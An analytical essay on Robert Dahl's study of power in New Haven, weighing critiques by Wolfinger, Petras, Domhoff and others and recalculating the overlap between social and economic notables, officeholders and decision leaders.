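
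Celentano's victory fits both Wolfinger's theory and Dahl's, since it came at the stage when Dahl expected a group to produce citywide candidates. The theories differ on what happens next, and there the Italian vote of the late 1950s favours Wolfinger's. Wolfinger's theory also gives some support to Petras, since it implies that even the politics of immigrant votes had to wait for candidates with education and a respectable occupation.

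Trojanowski tested Wolfinger's idea against the results of city elections in South Bend, Indiana, from 1905 to 1929. In 1921 Frank Bilinski, a Democrat, became the city's first Polish candidate for mayor. Afterwards Poles were at least somewhat more likely to vote Democratic than before, as Wolfinger would have predicted. But the effect was not large, and Poles had already voted as a group before a Pole ran for mayor, heavily supporting Poles who ran for lesser offices.

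Wolfinger also gave two reasons why the loyalty might outlast its cause. He cited evidence that as many as 80 per cent of voters shared their parents' party, so an Italian family that turned Republican for Celentano might stay Republican after forgetting why. He also suggested that the people most attached to the group would remain in its old neighbourhood while others left for the suburbs. Trojanowski found both reasons weaker by the 1980s, when fewer people shared their parents' party and newer studies had not confirmed the prediction about neighbourhoods.

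In an article partly reprinted in *Ethnic Dynamics in American Society*, Michael Parenti (1967), another political scientist, suspected that Dahl and Wolfinger were both trying to explain the effects of an assimilation that was not taking place. He distinguished acculturation, which is adopting American habits, from assimilation, which is joining the wider society's families, clubs and friendships. An Italian-American lawyer might speak only English and live comfortably but still marry, worship and socialise among Italians. Dahl's final stage depends on people like this lawyer looking outside the group for friends and spouses, and Parenti argued that higher incomes and more schooling had not led them to do so.

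Later elections fit Dahl's account better. According to Luconi, Geraldine Ferraro, the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 1984, appealed openly to Italian-American pride but won only 39 per cent of Italian-American votes. In 1996 the campaign manager for Joseph Paolino, who was seeking a congressional nomination in Rhode Island, said it was time for Italian-Americans to send one of their own to Congress. Italian-American voters criticised the remark harshly, and Paolino lost. This is close to the embarrassment Dahl predicted, though it came more than thirty years after the date he gave for New Haven's Italians.

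Luconi found that, from the late 1960s, Italian-Americans increasingly voted as whites. In Chicago's 1983 mayoral election, 90.4 per cent of them backed Bernard Epton, who was white but not Italian, against Harold Washington, who was black. Italian loyalty had weakened, but a broader racial loyalty had partly replaced it, and voters had not simply moved on to shared benefits as Dahl had expected.

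Dahl was therefore wrong about the timing and only partly right about the cause. The delay hardly weakens his account of dispersed inequality in the 1950s and may even support it. If Italians were still voting together, their leaders had a source of popularity that rich men of other backgrounds could not easily take over.

### What a list of mayors can prove

A more serious problem is that Dahl judged the past and the present by different standards. He studied actual decisions for the 1950s, as he had said Hunter and Mills should have. For the previous century and a half, he relied mostly on the social backgrounds of officeholders, much as Mills had.

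Petras objected forcefully that the occupations of officeholders reveal very little about the interests they served. He wanted to know, for example, how the mayors and parties of each period had treated trade unions, and whether they had left business free to decide how the city would grow and who would share the income. Stone and Whelan similarly write that one of the largely unexamined assumptions of Dahl's study is that mayoral election results track the flow of power over time.

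Dahl had a partial defence in the case of the patricians. He called them an overt political elite, who "made no bones about their dominance" and visibly monopolised every important public office. They also ran the churches, the schools and the economy. No richer or grander group existed for whom they might have been acting, so it is reasonable to infer from their offices that they ruled.

The same inference is much weaker for the end of their rule, and weaker still for the end of the entrepreneurs' rule. When rich men stop being mayors, they may have lost control of the city, or they may have found that other people will run it to their satisfaction. The list of mayors would look the same in both cases. The Lynds had described the second case in Muncie, and Dahl could not rule it out for New Haven in 1910 or 1930 by showing that the mayor was a lawyer of Irish descent.

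Dahl's claims about resources are better supported. Public office is itself a political resource, so a list of officeholders is direct evidence of who had it. If rich families held the mayor's office in 1850 and seldom did in 1950, then the same people no longer usually had both wealth and office, whatever went on behind the scenes. This supports the claim that inequalities became dispersed. Dahl's further statement that "an elite no longer rules New Haven" is about influence, so it has to rest on his study of decisions in the 1950s, including his evidence on how rarely the notables led.

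### Did the rich lose office or leave it?

Petras explained the same sequence differently. He argued that manufacturers took part in city government while industry was local because they needed it. As firms became national and power moved to Washington, local office mattered less to manufacturers, and they left it to people of lower status, who used it to advance themselves. In his view, the ex-plebes had gained only what big business no longer wanted. Their rise coincided with a growing concentration of economic power, and Petras did not consider it a democratic advance.

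Petras drew his main support from other cities. The Lynds had found that politicians of humbler origins also replaced leading families in Muncie, although its population was fairly homogeneous. From this, Petras inferred that ethnic politics could not be the underlying cause of the change in New Haven. He also cited W. Lloyd Warner's study of "Yankee City," Warner's name for a New England town where local families had once owned the shoe factories and answered to local opinion. Later, managers in distant offices set the policies, and neither the workers nor the town had a say.

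Muncie shows that rich men can withdraw from office without mass immigration. But immigration may still have mattered in New Haven, where two-thirds of the residents in 1910 were immigrants or their children. To choose between the explanations, we would need to know whether businessmen ran for mayor and lost or stopped running. Petras presented no evidence on this for New Haven, and a chart of the winners does not show who ran and lost.

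The timing fits Petras's argument poorly. The ex-plebes reached the mayoralty around 1900, when, as Shertzer notes, American cities were investing heavily in sanitation and transport. Rae's history, *City: Urbanism and Its End* (2003), describes New Haven at about 1910 as a tightly centralised industrial city in which business, politics and social life were closely connected. Shelterforce calls this arguably the city's industrial high point. Local office was still well worth holding when men of immigrant background began to win it. Petras's argument fits the following decades better, and it may explain why business leaders did not try to return to office.

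Rae also gives reasons not to treat Dahl's three periods as a law of development. He traces the city of 1910 to an unusual combination of nineteenth-century transport, energy sources and mass immigration, and sees "nothing inevitable or even predictable" about it. Stone and Whelan attribute to Dahl the belief that modernisation is a master process that separates social, economic and political roles as societies advance. If Rae is right, different groups came to hold different resources in New Haven because of circumstances that other cities might not share and that did not last in New Haven itself. Shelterforce's reviewer objects that Rae defines urbanism so narrowly that its end is almost true by definition. That is a fair criticism of his definition, but it doesn't undermine his argument about circumstances.

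Rae had worked in the city's government, and the experience convinced him that it was weak within a larger system of power. His view matters for judging what the ex-plebes had won, because an office can lose much of its value while passing from the rich to the popular if employers and residents leave and take their taxes with them. In the 1950s, however, federal money for urban renewal made the mayor's office more valuable again, and Lee, who had no fortune of his own, was in a position to use it.

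## How many notables were also decision leaders

Dahl drew up two lists of notables to find out whether New Haven's richest and most eminent people still made the city's decisions in the 1950s. He compared the lists with the people who held office in 1957 and 1958 and with the decade's decision leaders.

### Dahl's two lists

Dahl identified high society by the debutante balls at the New Haven Lawn Club, formal dances at which prominent families presented their daughters. In the appendix to *Who Governs?* he defined the Social Notables as those invited in 1951, 1958 or 1959, and there were 231 of them. Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, describes them as 231 families that attended. A family that was invited but didn't attend would meet Dahl's definition but not Domhoff's. If the 231 were families rather than individuals, the number of people was probably larger, because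 a family usually has more than one adult.

The Economic Notables numbered 238. A person could qualify in any of these ways:

- as president or chairman of a corporation whose property was among the city's fifty highest assessments in any year from 1953 to 1957;
- as an owner, alone or in a group, of property in the city assessed at $250,000 or more in those years;
- as a director of at least three firms of a certain size, meaning $250,000 of assessed property, fifty employees in manufacturing or twenty-five in retailing;
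- as a director of any New Haven bank.

In the main text of the book Dahl also named the heads of banks and public utilities, many of whom would have qualified anyway.

These rules included people whose property or companies differed greatly in value. The threshold for a property owner was about one-ninetieth of the $22 million assessment of the United Illuminating Company, whose president was also on the list. One board seat was enough to qualify someone if it was at a bank, but not if it was at a large factory.

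Only 24 people were on both Dahl's list of Social Notables and his list of leading business people, about one in ten of each. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, thought this cast doubt on the habit among Dahl's critics of treating high society and the business leadership as the same people, and on Dahl's lists he was plainly right.

Yet an overlap of 24 is far more than chance would produce. Dahl's figures imply that he compared the notables with a population of about 113,000, roughly the number of adults in the city. Two lists of 231 and 238 names drawn at random from that population would share, on average, 231 × 238 ÷ 113,000, or about 0.5 names. The real overlap was nearly fifty times as large. Leading businessmen in New Haven were therefore much more likely than their neighbours to belong to high society, though most did not.

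### Domhoff's wider lists

Domhoff thought Dahl's list of Social Notables had too few people to represent the local upper class. He called the list of Economic Notables a "grab bag" of large firms, small firms and individual property owners, and thought it could not show whether the city had a cohesive business community.

Dahl counted people as high society if they belonged to any of three clubs: the Lawn Club, with about 500 local members, the New Haven Country Club, with about 650, and the Graduate Club, a men's club in the city centre with a little over 400. He relied partly on a study of New Haven by August Hollingshead and Fredrick Redlich (1958), who had judged private clubs the most accurate guide to a family's class.

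The three memberships add up to about 1,550, but some people belonged to more than one club. The Lawn Club shared 113 members with the Graduate Club and 76 with the Country Club. The Graduate and Country Clubs shared 56, and 17 people belonged to all three. Counting each person once gives a little over 1,320, close to Domhoff's total of roughly 1,350 families. He put these families at about 0.8 per cent of the population of New Haven County, but the county had more than 600,000 people by 1960, so his percentage makes sense only as a share of families.

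Domhoff also obtained attendance lists for the balls of 1958 and 1959. Of the 198 couples or individuals who came, 70 per cent belonged to at least one of the clubs and 29 per cent to two or more. He took this as a sign that the ball was part of the upper-class scene, which seems fair. But the other 30 per cent belonged to none of the clubs, so his list is not simply a longer version of Dahl's.

Domhoff identified the business leaders through interlocking directorships, which arise when the same person sits on the boards of two companies. He began with the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank and followed the links from there. His supplement, *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven: More Details*, reports a network of 416 people, 97 of whom lived outside greater New Haven, in Hartford, Boston, New York and elsewhere. The network included the five law firms with four or more partners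 and 54 of the area's companies with at least $1 million in assets. The supplement counts 69 such companies and the main article counts 60, so the network covered either 78 or 90 per cent of them.

The bank had 52 connections to 28 other organisations, more than any other company. Connecticut Savings Bank came next with 43 connections to 22 organisations, and the New Haven Water Company followed with 27 connections to 15. Of the 33 largest industrial firms with headquarters in the area, 32 had at least one link to the network.

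Domhoff denies that the First New Haven National Bank came out at the centre because the search started there. He is mostly right, because a company has the same number of connections wherever the search begins. The size of the bank's board did help, though, since 25 directors have more opportunities to sit on other boards than eight or ten do. Domhoff also found support for the bank's importance in one of Dahl's own interviews. Harold Grabino, a lawyer at the city's Redevelopment Agency, had told one of Dahl's assistants that the bank was "at the top of the power structure".

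Unlike Dahl, Domhoff did not count a rich landlord who sat on no boards as a business leader. He did count the partners in the main law firms, whom Dahl included only if they qualified in some other way. Domhoff's approach also showed Yale's ties to local business. Eleven of its trustees, officers and professors, some of them retired, were directors of local businesses, and eight of the eleven belonged to at least one of the three clubs. The university's secretary, Reuben Holden, was a director of Connecticut Savings Bank and a member of both the Lawn Club and the Graduate Club. As a bank director, Holden would have met Dahl's test for an Economic Notable too, but a list of individual names does not show how many of them came from the same institution.

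With these lists, the overlap between business and high society looks very different:

| Business leaders in Domhoff's network | Number | In at least one of the three clubs |
|---|---|---|
| All local directors and law partners | 319 | 56% |
| Local people on two or more boards | 91 | 80% |
| Men on three boards | 25 | 76% |
| Men on four or more boards | 15 | 90% |
| Directors of the First New Haven National Bank | 25 | 96% |

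Domhoff concluded that the more central a man was in business, the more likely he was to belong to the social elite. His figures support this mainly when men on one board are compared with men on several. Of the 319 men, 56 per cent were in a club. Among the 91 on several boards the share was 80 per cent, which implies about 46 per cent among the other 228. Club membership does not rise steadily beyond two boards, and the highest category has only fifteen men.

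Dahl found an overlap of 10 per cent between business leaders and high society, while Domhoff found 56 per cent. But Domhoff's list of high society is nearly six times as long as Dahl's, and a longer list will include more business leaders even if nothing else changes. Multiplying Dahl's 10 per cent by the ratio of the lists' lengths gives 59 per cent, slightly more than Domhoff found. This comparison is rough, because the lists of business leaders also differ and both men mixed families with individuals. Still, it suggests that Dahl and Domhoff found about the same tendency for business leaders to belong to high society and disagreed mostly about how far down the social scale high society extended.

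Domhoff's list is probably the better guide to who mixed with whom, because people belong to clubs for years, whereas an invitation to one of three balls depends on who was giving and attending parties at the time. Belonging to the same club also gave bankers and lawyers regular occasions to meet. But 1,350 families is a large number for a ruling elite, and finding most bank directors in a group that size is less remarkable than finding them among the top 231 would be. On the question of cumulative inequality, the two results are broadly consistent, since most of the city's leading business people had high social standing but few had the highest.

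### Offices in 1957 and 1958

Dahl next counted how many notables held office, including minor office, in each of his three issue-areas. There were nearly 500 party and elective offices, 131 offices in public education and 435 offices in redevelopment. Most of the redevelopment offices were unpaid places on the Citizens Action Commission and its committees. Lee had set up the commission, a body of prominent residents, to build support for his programme.

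| Issue-area | Offices | Social Notables | Economic Notables | Number of either group expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party and elective offices | Nearly 500 | 2 (0.4%) | 6 (1.2%) | About 1 |
| Public education | 131 | 2 (1.5%) | 0 | About 0.3 |
| Urban redevelopment | 435 | 24 (5.5%) | 48 (11%) | About 0.9 |

The 24 Social Notables in redevelopment and the 24 people on both of Dahl's lists are different groups that happen to be the same size. The first includes Social Notables with a place in redevelopment, whether or not they were important in business, and the second includes people who were both Social and Economic Notables, whether or not they held any office. *Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of *Who Governs?*, points out that Dahl gave a third total as 24 on one page and as a different number sixty pages later, in his account of redevelopment.

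Social and Economic Notables together held between 48 and 72 redevelopment offices, or between 11 and 17 per cent of the total. The exact number is uncertain because the lists overlap, and some of the 24 Social Notables in these offices may also have been among the 48 Economic Notables.

The last column of the table depends on the notables' share of the population, which we can work out from Dahl's remark that the Social Notables held about 27 times as many redevelopment offices as they would have by chance. They held 24 of 435, or 5.5 per cent, and one twenty-seventh of that is 0.2 per cent. There were 231 Social Notables, which implies a population of about 113,000. New Haven had some 160,000 inhabitants, so Dahl must have compared the notables with adults only, which makes sense for a count of officeholders.

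The same calculation for the Economic Notables gives an over-representation ratio of about 52 in redevelopment. If no one held two offices, one in five Economic Notables held a redevelopment office, as did one in ten Social Notables. In party and elective offices, the Social Notables had about twice the share expected by chance and the Economic Notables almost six times, but these ratios are based on only two and six people respectively. Little can be concluded from the absence of Economic Notables in education either, because a random group of 238 adults would have had an expected 0.3 members in those offices, and so probably none.

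Dahl was right that notables were scarce in the parties and the schools, where other people held more than 98 per cent of the offices. But the number of notables in office was small mainly because New Haven had so few of them. On these figures, only the Economic Notables in education held a smaller share of the offices than their share of the population.

The three fields were also not equally important. A total of all offices would count a seat on a party's ward committee the same as a seat on a body that dealt with rebuilding the city centre. Redevelopment was exceptionally large in New Haven. By a measure of federal grants for 1966 that Wolfinger cites, the city's programme came to $790 per resident, against an average of less than $54 for all cities. The notables held most of their offices in redevelopment, the field where the most public money was being spent.

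### Decision leaders in the 1950s

Since many officeholders do nothing with their offices, Dahl also looked for people who had successfully initiated or vetoed an important proposal. Fifty people had done so. Eight of them were Social Notables, and only two of the eight ranked among the top five leaders in any issue-area, both in education.

The test is harder to apply than it sounds. *Power in New Haven* criticizes Dahl for never explaining what he meant by a veto, and takes the word to mean that one person, or at least a minority, prevents a measure from passing. That would be a stricter test than the one for initiators, who only need to start something that succeeds with other people's help. The equivalent test for opponents would be whether they started the opposition that defeated a proposal. Under the stricter meaning, a banker who was the first to object to a plan might not count as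 a leader if many people helped defeat it.

Successfully initiating a proposal does not always mean having the power to get it through alone. *Power in New Haven* gives the example of Sidney Silverman, the British Member of Parliament who initiated the bill that abolished hanging. The bill was going to fail until the government rearranged the order of business so that it would pass. In New Haven, someone could similarly become a decision leader by suggesting a project that Mayor Lee liked. Notables might look more influential than they were if they got credit for a success that was really Lee's, or less influential if Lee got credit for one that had depended on their support.

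Counting leaders also doesn't show how much each of them did. Among the fifty, a person with one success counts the same as the mayor. Dahl counted 57 successes in redevelopment, and about half belonged to Lee and his development administrator, Edward Logue.

This limits how many successes the Economic Notables could have had in redevelopment by Dahl's measure. Even if every remaining success had been theirs, they would have had no more than Lee and Logue together. That would be about 0.6 successes for each of the 48 Economic Notables who held redevelopment offices, against an average of about fourteen for each of the two officials. However, even one Economic Notable among the fifty leaders would have been nearly ten times as many as chance would produce, since the expected number for a group of 238 people out of 113,000 is about 0.1.

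The totals count every success equally, although getting a new shopping district approved is a bigger achievement than getting one street added to a plan. Dahl had been cautious about treating successes as equal in *The Concept of Power* (1957), an article on how to define and measure power. As *Power in New Haven* notes, he accepted there that researchers could sometimes consider comparable decisions together, but said that which decisions were comparable depended on the subject of the research. Since Lee and Logue ran the programme, they may have had many small successes as well as the large ones, and giving the large ones more weight could raise or lower their half of the total.

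Social Notables were also almost as common among the top leaders as among decision leaders as a whole. Dahl remarks that only two of them reached the top five, but the three issue-areas had just fifteen such places in total. Two out of fifteen is 13 per cent, and Social Notables made up 16 per cent of all decision leaders. In education, they had two of the top five places, though they held only two of the 131 offices in that field. One person more or less would change these percentages considerably, but there is no sign here that the Social Notables who became leaders were confined to the lower ranks.

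### Sixteen per cent, 3.5 per cent and eighty times

From the same eight people it is possible to calculate three figures that leave very different impressions:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decision leaders who were Social Notables | 8 ÷ 50 | 16% |
| Share of Social Notables who were decision leaders | 8 ÷ 231 | 3.5% |
| Over-representation ratio among decision leaders | 16% ÷ 0.204% | About 78 |

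Notables made up 16 per cent of the decision leaders, so high society did not supply most of them. Forty-two of the fifty came from outside it. This comparison mattered most to Dahl because a theory in which a small social elite openly makes the decisions predicts a figure close to 100 per cent.

Eight of the 231 Social Notables, or 3.5 per cent, were decision leaders, so being a Social Notable was far from enough to make someone a leader. But the percentage was bound to be low because there were only fifty decision leaders. Even if all fifty had been Social Notables, just 22 per cent of the Social Notables would have been leaders. The 3.5 per cent is therefore not, by itself, evidence that high society had little to do with running the city.

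The ratio of about 78 compares Social Notables with all adults. Fifty of the 113,000 adults were leaders, or one in 2,260, while eight of the 231 Social Notables were, or one in 29. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 78 again, so the ratio is the same whether one starts from the leaders or from the notables. Of the other 112,769 adults, 42 were leaders, or one in about 2,700, so a Social Notable was 93 times as likely as another adult to be a decision leader.

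The ratio measures how unequal the chances of becoming a leader were, and in New Haven they were extremely unequal. A ratio this high does not mean that the group was in charge, because very small groups produce very large ratios whenever they have any leaders at all. If a city had fifty leaders and a single family of four supplied one of them, the family would be over-represented more than 500 times but would still have only one of the fifty leaders.

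The overlap between notables and leaders bears on whether resources were cumulative. If high social standing had no connection with influence over decisions, the expected number of Social Notables among the fifty leaders would have been 0.1, but there were eight. Standing and direct influence went together much more often than chance would predict, even though most people with one did not have the other. These figures are compatible with Dahl's statement that people rich in one resource were often poor in others, but not with the stronger claim that having one resource made no difference to a person's chances of having influence. The figures don't show why standing and influence were connected. The eight may have become leaders because of their standing, or because their families could also afford good schooling and unpaid committee work.

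Dahl wrote that the notables, like other groups in the city from the black residents of Dixwell Avenue to schoolteachers, sometimes had their way and sometimes did not. *Power in New Haven* quotes a reply by C. T. Burtenshaw (1968), who observed that no decision-maker from 1950 to 1957 seems to have been black. Black residents made up a little less than 5 per cent of New Haven in the late 1930s, and their share was growing. At 5 per cent, they would have had two or three of the fifty leaders by chance. They had few resources and apparently no leaders, while the Social Notables, a group at most one-twentieth the size, had eight. Both groups may have won some disputes and lost others, but only the Social Notables had members among the people who made the proposals.

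### Notables who lived in the suburbs

All of these ratios compare the notables with the adults of New Haven, but Wolfinger reports that only about a third of the notables lived in the city. Some of Dahl's critics had argued that suburban notables had little reason to care about the city's schools or party nominations. Wolfinger replied that the Economic Notables qualified by controlling property in New Haven, wherever they lived, and so had a stake in its politics. That is a good reply on taxes and redevelopment, but it does less to explain why a businessman whose children went to school in another town would want a place on New Haven's school board. It also doesn't cover the Social Notables, who qualified by being invited to a ball.

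Residence also matters, because someone who lives in a suburb cannot normally run for alderman in the city. For party and elective offices, it therefore makes more sense to count only the notables who lived in the city. If a third of each group did, that leaves about 77 Social Notables and 79 Economic Notables, and each group would have held about a third of one office by chance, out of nearly 500. The two Social Notables in such offices are then about six times the expected number, instead of about two times, and the six Economic Notables are about seventeen times the expected number, instead of about six times. This assumes that all eight officeholders lived in the city, which is likely for those in elective posts but less certain for those in minor party positions.

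The problem is different in redevelopment, because Lee could appoint a suburban banker to a committee. The notables should therefore be compared with all the adults he could have appointed, in both the city and the suburbs. If that population was twice as large as the city's, the Social Notables made up 0.1 per cent of it instead of 0.2, and they were over-represented in redevelopment offices by a factor of about 54 instead of 27. Both corrections raise the ratios, because Dahl counted suburban notables but left other suburban residents out of the population he compared them with.

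Another uncertainty works in the opposite direction. If the 231 Social Notables were families, as Domhoff says, and each family had two adults who could have become leaders, the group contained 462 people. Their share of the city's adults would double to 0.4 per cent, and their over-representation among the decision leaders would fall from about 78 times to 39. The proportion of notables who were leaders would also halve, to 1.7 per cent.

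An exact ratio would require knowing where each of the eight leaders lived and how many adults each invitation covered. With any of these adjustments, Social Notables would still be far overrepresented among the decision leaders, although 42 of the 50 leaders were not Social Notables.

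## Whether weak overlap shows weak influence

From his counts Dahl concluded that the Economic Notables were "simply one of the many groups" whose members now and then influenced city officials. Few notables appeared among the decision leaders, but getting from that fact to his conclusion takes four assumptions:

- People with influence successfully initiate or veto proposals.
- The decisions Dahl studied are a fair sample of the ones that mattered.
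- The notables did not act through other people.
- The notables' indirect influence was limited, so officials did not regularly trim their plans to suit them.

A group with few decision leaders has little influence if all four assumptions hold, but it could still have a great deal if any of them fails.

Dahl called initiating and vetoing only a "rough test" of influence. He also gave people credit for initiating policies that nobody opposed, which his own 1958 test would have excluded. An unopposed success shows that someone was active, but not that he could have overcome opposition.

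### When redevelopment began

To decide who initiated a programme, a researcher has to decide when it started. In Dahl's account, New Haven's redevelopment was at a standstill until Richard Lee became mayor in 1954. Domhoff, who searched the archives of the Chamber of Commerce and of the city's planning and redevelopment agencies, starts the story in 1941.

In 1943 Maurice Rotival, a visiting professor of planning at Yale, drew up a plan for the city that would set aside Oak Street, a poor district between the university and the hospital, for institutions. A year later Douglas Orr, an architect whose clients included Yale, the hospital and the telephone company, wrote that the land was too valuable for its existing housing. He wanted to replace it with shops, roads into the centre, doctors' offices, and homes for professionals and graduate students. According to Domhoff, the first project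 of Lee's programme carried out Orr's recommendations exactly.

Dahl knew of earlier plans. He thought they had failed because they were expensive, the city had no political process for agreeing on one, and officials saw little to gain from pushing them. Domhoff accepts the point about expense but otherwise blames decisions that New Haven could not make alone. Army engineers finished deepening the harbour only in 1948. The state had to settle the route of a new turnpike before the city could move its food market and free the land near Oak Street. The programme also depended on a change in federal law in 1954, a ruling by the state's highest court that urban renewal was constitutional, and the state's agreement to pay for a highway. On this account, Lee took office just as these obstacles were being removed.

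Domhoff's best evidence comes from one of Dahl's own interviews. The federal government would not sign a contract until a private body had made a firm offer for the cleared land, and at Oak Street Yale made that offer. Yale's president, A. Whitney Griswold, said that Lee and his administrator Logue had repeatedly testified that the project "would have died aborning" without Yale's bid. He called the bid enlightened self-interest, since Yale was short of housing. The Redevelopment Agency had first met with Yale's top officials about the district in October 1951, more than two years before Lee took office.

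This is a serious problem for Dahl's view of Yale as politically weak. It also exposes a gap in his measure. Yale could have stopped the project by withdrawing, and Dahl could then have recorded a veto. Because Yale went ahead, a count of vetoes misses that power.

Domhoff is less convincing when he attributes the size of the programme almost entirely to Yale. By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 per resident in federal renewal grants, compared with $453 in Newark and $409 in Boston, the next highest cities. Yale had a useful friend in Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee and a senator on the committee responsible for urban renewal. But New Haven also had an unusually able staff, and the size of the grants doesn't show which was the main cause.

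Wanting a programme is also different from getting it adopted. Domhoff himself says that Lee and his aides devised the political and financial strategy, and that business leaders could not get the landowners and shopkeepers to cooperate. Most of the leading businessmen ended up playing little part. Dahl's measure credits Lee, which is right if the question is who got Oak Street rebuilt, but Orr, Rotival and the institutions around them deserve much of the credit for deciding what should replace the old houses.

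### The choice of decisions

Domhoff thinks Dahl could learn little about business from two of his three issue-areas. Domhoff calls nominations a procedure for choosing officeholders rather than a dispute over policy, and he sees no evidence that business had reason to care which candidate won. He also notes that both parties required their leaders to live in the city, which excluded most notables. The point about residency is fair, but the rest of the objection goes too far, because anyone who could pick the mayor would have had power over everything the mayor did.

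In education, Dahl examined eight decisions made between 1953 and 1959, including an eye-testing programme, new procedures for promoting teachers, a scheme to deal with juvenile delinquency and proposals to spend more on school libraries. Nearly everyone who succeeded in these matters held an official position in the school system. Domhoff replies that none of these decisions mattered to the notables. Dahl had already given the reason, which was that most Social Notables and many Economic Notables who lived in New Haven sent their children to private schools.

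Business did care about the cost of the schools, which took between a quarter and a third of the city's budget. That cost was largely up to the Board of Finance, whose members the mayor appointed, mostly from business. The Board recommended a tax rate, which the elected aldermen could raise but not lower. It also prepared spending estimates, which the aldermen could cut but not increase, so the schools could get no more than the Board's estimate.

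In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientist Peter Bachrach and the economist Morton Baratz had already pointed out that Dahl discussed the city's tax rates in general terms but did not examine what the Board of Finance decided or how its decisions affected the schools. Domhoff concludes that business had a "hammerlock" on the school system. The rules alone don't establish that, because the mayor chose the Board's members. Showing that businessmen overruled him would require examples of school requests that he supported and the Board refused.

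Wolfinger cites explicit criteria for choosing issues by Nelson Polsby, another of Dahl's former students, and four more by Andrew McFarland. He says neither man specified where the line between important and unimportant issues should fall. Without such a line, a critic can always say that the decisions notables stayed out of were trivial, and a defender can reply that the critic is choosing issues to fit his conclusion.

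Some issues were missing because they had not yet become decisions. *Power in New Haven* observes that most of the important disputes that came to a head in the early 1960s concerned the treatment of black residents, including disputes over busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods and integrating housing estates. A study of the 1950s could still have examined why people with those grievances had not been able to force a decision earlier.

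### Acting through other people

A banker who controlled a party leader would not need to attend party meetings. Dahl meant his test to identify people who worked behind the scenes as well as those who worked in public, but it could identify the hidden ones only if someone he interviewed knew about them and was willing to talk.

John Golden's case shows how hard it is to identify an agent. He led the city's Democrats, and he was also a businessman and the director of a bank. A seat on the board of any New Haven bank was enough to make a man an Economic Notable, so Golden qualified. He could equally be described as a business leader who ran a political party or as a party leader who had done well in business. Dahl concluded that party leaders chose the candidates for mayor without help from the notables, which makes sense only if Golden was acting as a politician when he helped to choose them.

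Golden's positions don't show which description is right. It would help to know which career came first, and even more to know what he did when the interests of the banks and the Democrats conflicted. If he regularly sided with the banks in ways that hurt his party, it would be reasonable to call him the banks' agent. His membership in both groups supports neither description if he never had to choose between them.

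Domhoff makes a similar argument about Lee, whom he describes as "carrying water for the growth coalition and Yale University". He uses "growth coalition" to mean the downtown landowners, banks and businesses that stood to gain from development. Lee had been Yale's public relations man for ten years before he became mayor, and members of the Yale community, including a future dean of the law school, backed his 1953 campaign. Logue was the son-in-law of a senior Yale official. Morris Tyler, who represented Yale in its dealings with the Redevelopment Agency, was a close friend of Griswold's from college, a partner in a leading law firm and a director of the city's second-largest commercial bank.

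These connections gave Lee easy access to Yale and the banks, and gave them easy access to him. But Dahl reported that most of the Economic Notables had originally opposed Lee, which would be strange if he were their agent. Domhoff also accepts that Lee gained publicity and the hope of higher office from redevelopment, and that his party gained favours to hand out. If Lee got what he wanted and business got land, it is simpler to call them partners. As a partner, business would still have had more influence than Dahl's count suggests, because it could have refused to continue.

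### The Citizens Action Commission

The most disputed evidence in the book concerns the Citizens Action Commission, which Lee had set up to build support for redevelopment. Thirteen of its 24 members were Economic Notables, enough to outvote the rest if they had all agreed. Lee called the members "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven". In the interview that Stone and Whelan quote from Dahl's book, he explained that they controlled wealth and industries, represented banks, headed labour organisations and had built prestige through years of charitable work.

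Yet the Commission almost never changed anything Lee put before it. Dahl took this as a sign that Lee directed the programme, while the members lent their names to it and helped reassure the public. Dahl also noticed that Lee was very good at judging in advance what the Commission would support or reject, and shaped his proposals accordingly.

Bachrach and Baratz took up this last point. Political scientists already called it the law of anticipated reactions, meaning that people adjust what they do to the response they expect. If Lee dropped whatever the Commission would have disliked, its members had no reason to object to what remained. Their silence might show that they were powerless, but Bachrach and Baratz wrote that it might "as plausibly" show that they were so powerful that Lee never risked a quarrel with them.

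We cannot tell from the Commission's record which of these readings is right. Suppose, for example, that Lee is planning how many cheap flats to include in a new district, and the businessmen on the Commission want few.

| What is going on | Flats Lee would like | Most the Commission would accept | Flats Lee proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee defers to the Commission | 500 | 200 | 200 | Approved unchanged |
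| They happen to agree | 200 | 500 | 200 | Approved unchanged |
| Lee wins the Commission over | 200 | 50 at first, 200 after he has talked to the members | 200 | Approved unchanged |

The minutes of the meeting would be identical in all three cases. When Lee defers, the city gets 300 fewer flats because of the Commission's influence, although no member has said a word. When they agree, that influence does not reduce the number. When Lee wins the members over, he influences them, moving them from 50 flats to 200. To tell these cases apart, we have to know what Lee wanted before he thought about the Commission, or what its members thought before he spoke to them.

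Wolfinger, who had spent a year in City Hall, believed that Mayor Lee had won over the Commission's members. He describes businessmen joining the Commission and coming to support Lee's plans through "conversion and co-optation". He objects that Bachrach and Baratz treated the Commission's silence as Dahl's only evidence that business did not dominate renewal, when Dahl had presented much more. He also cites a 1971 study in which Russell Murphy reported that by the early 1960s the Commission had a somewhat tarnished reputation as a tool of the mayor.

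Wolfinger's observations are better evidence than the reputation. Most residents saw only that the Commission approved whatever Lee proposed, and they would have seen the same thing if Lee had been deferring to the Commission.

Dahl was also inconsistent about anticipated reactions. He credited ordinary voters with considerable indirect influence because politicians kept the next election in mind, and Wolfinger confirms from direct observation that Lee and his chief lieutenants constantly did so. By the same reasoning, the Commission had indirect influence whenever Lee gave up something he wanted because he expected it to object. Dahl did not try to find out how often this happened, and Bachrach and Baratz could not, because they had no evidence of their own from New Haven.

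### What business had and what it lacked

Dahl thought the Economic Notables had some means of influence, and in *Who Governs?* he listed their assets and liabilities. They had money, social standing and control of large firms. They also benefited from a belief, which he found throughout the city and among trade unionists as well as employers, that making a profit was proper and even admirable. Politicians therefore did not have to apologise for helping business.

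But the Notables had very few votes, many of them lived outside the city, and they often disagreed with one another. Dahl's main example of their weakness was redevelopment. Few local policies could have mattered more to them than saving the city centre, but they could neither agree on a programme nor get one adopted, even under a Republican mayor who was anxious to keep their support.

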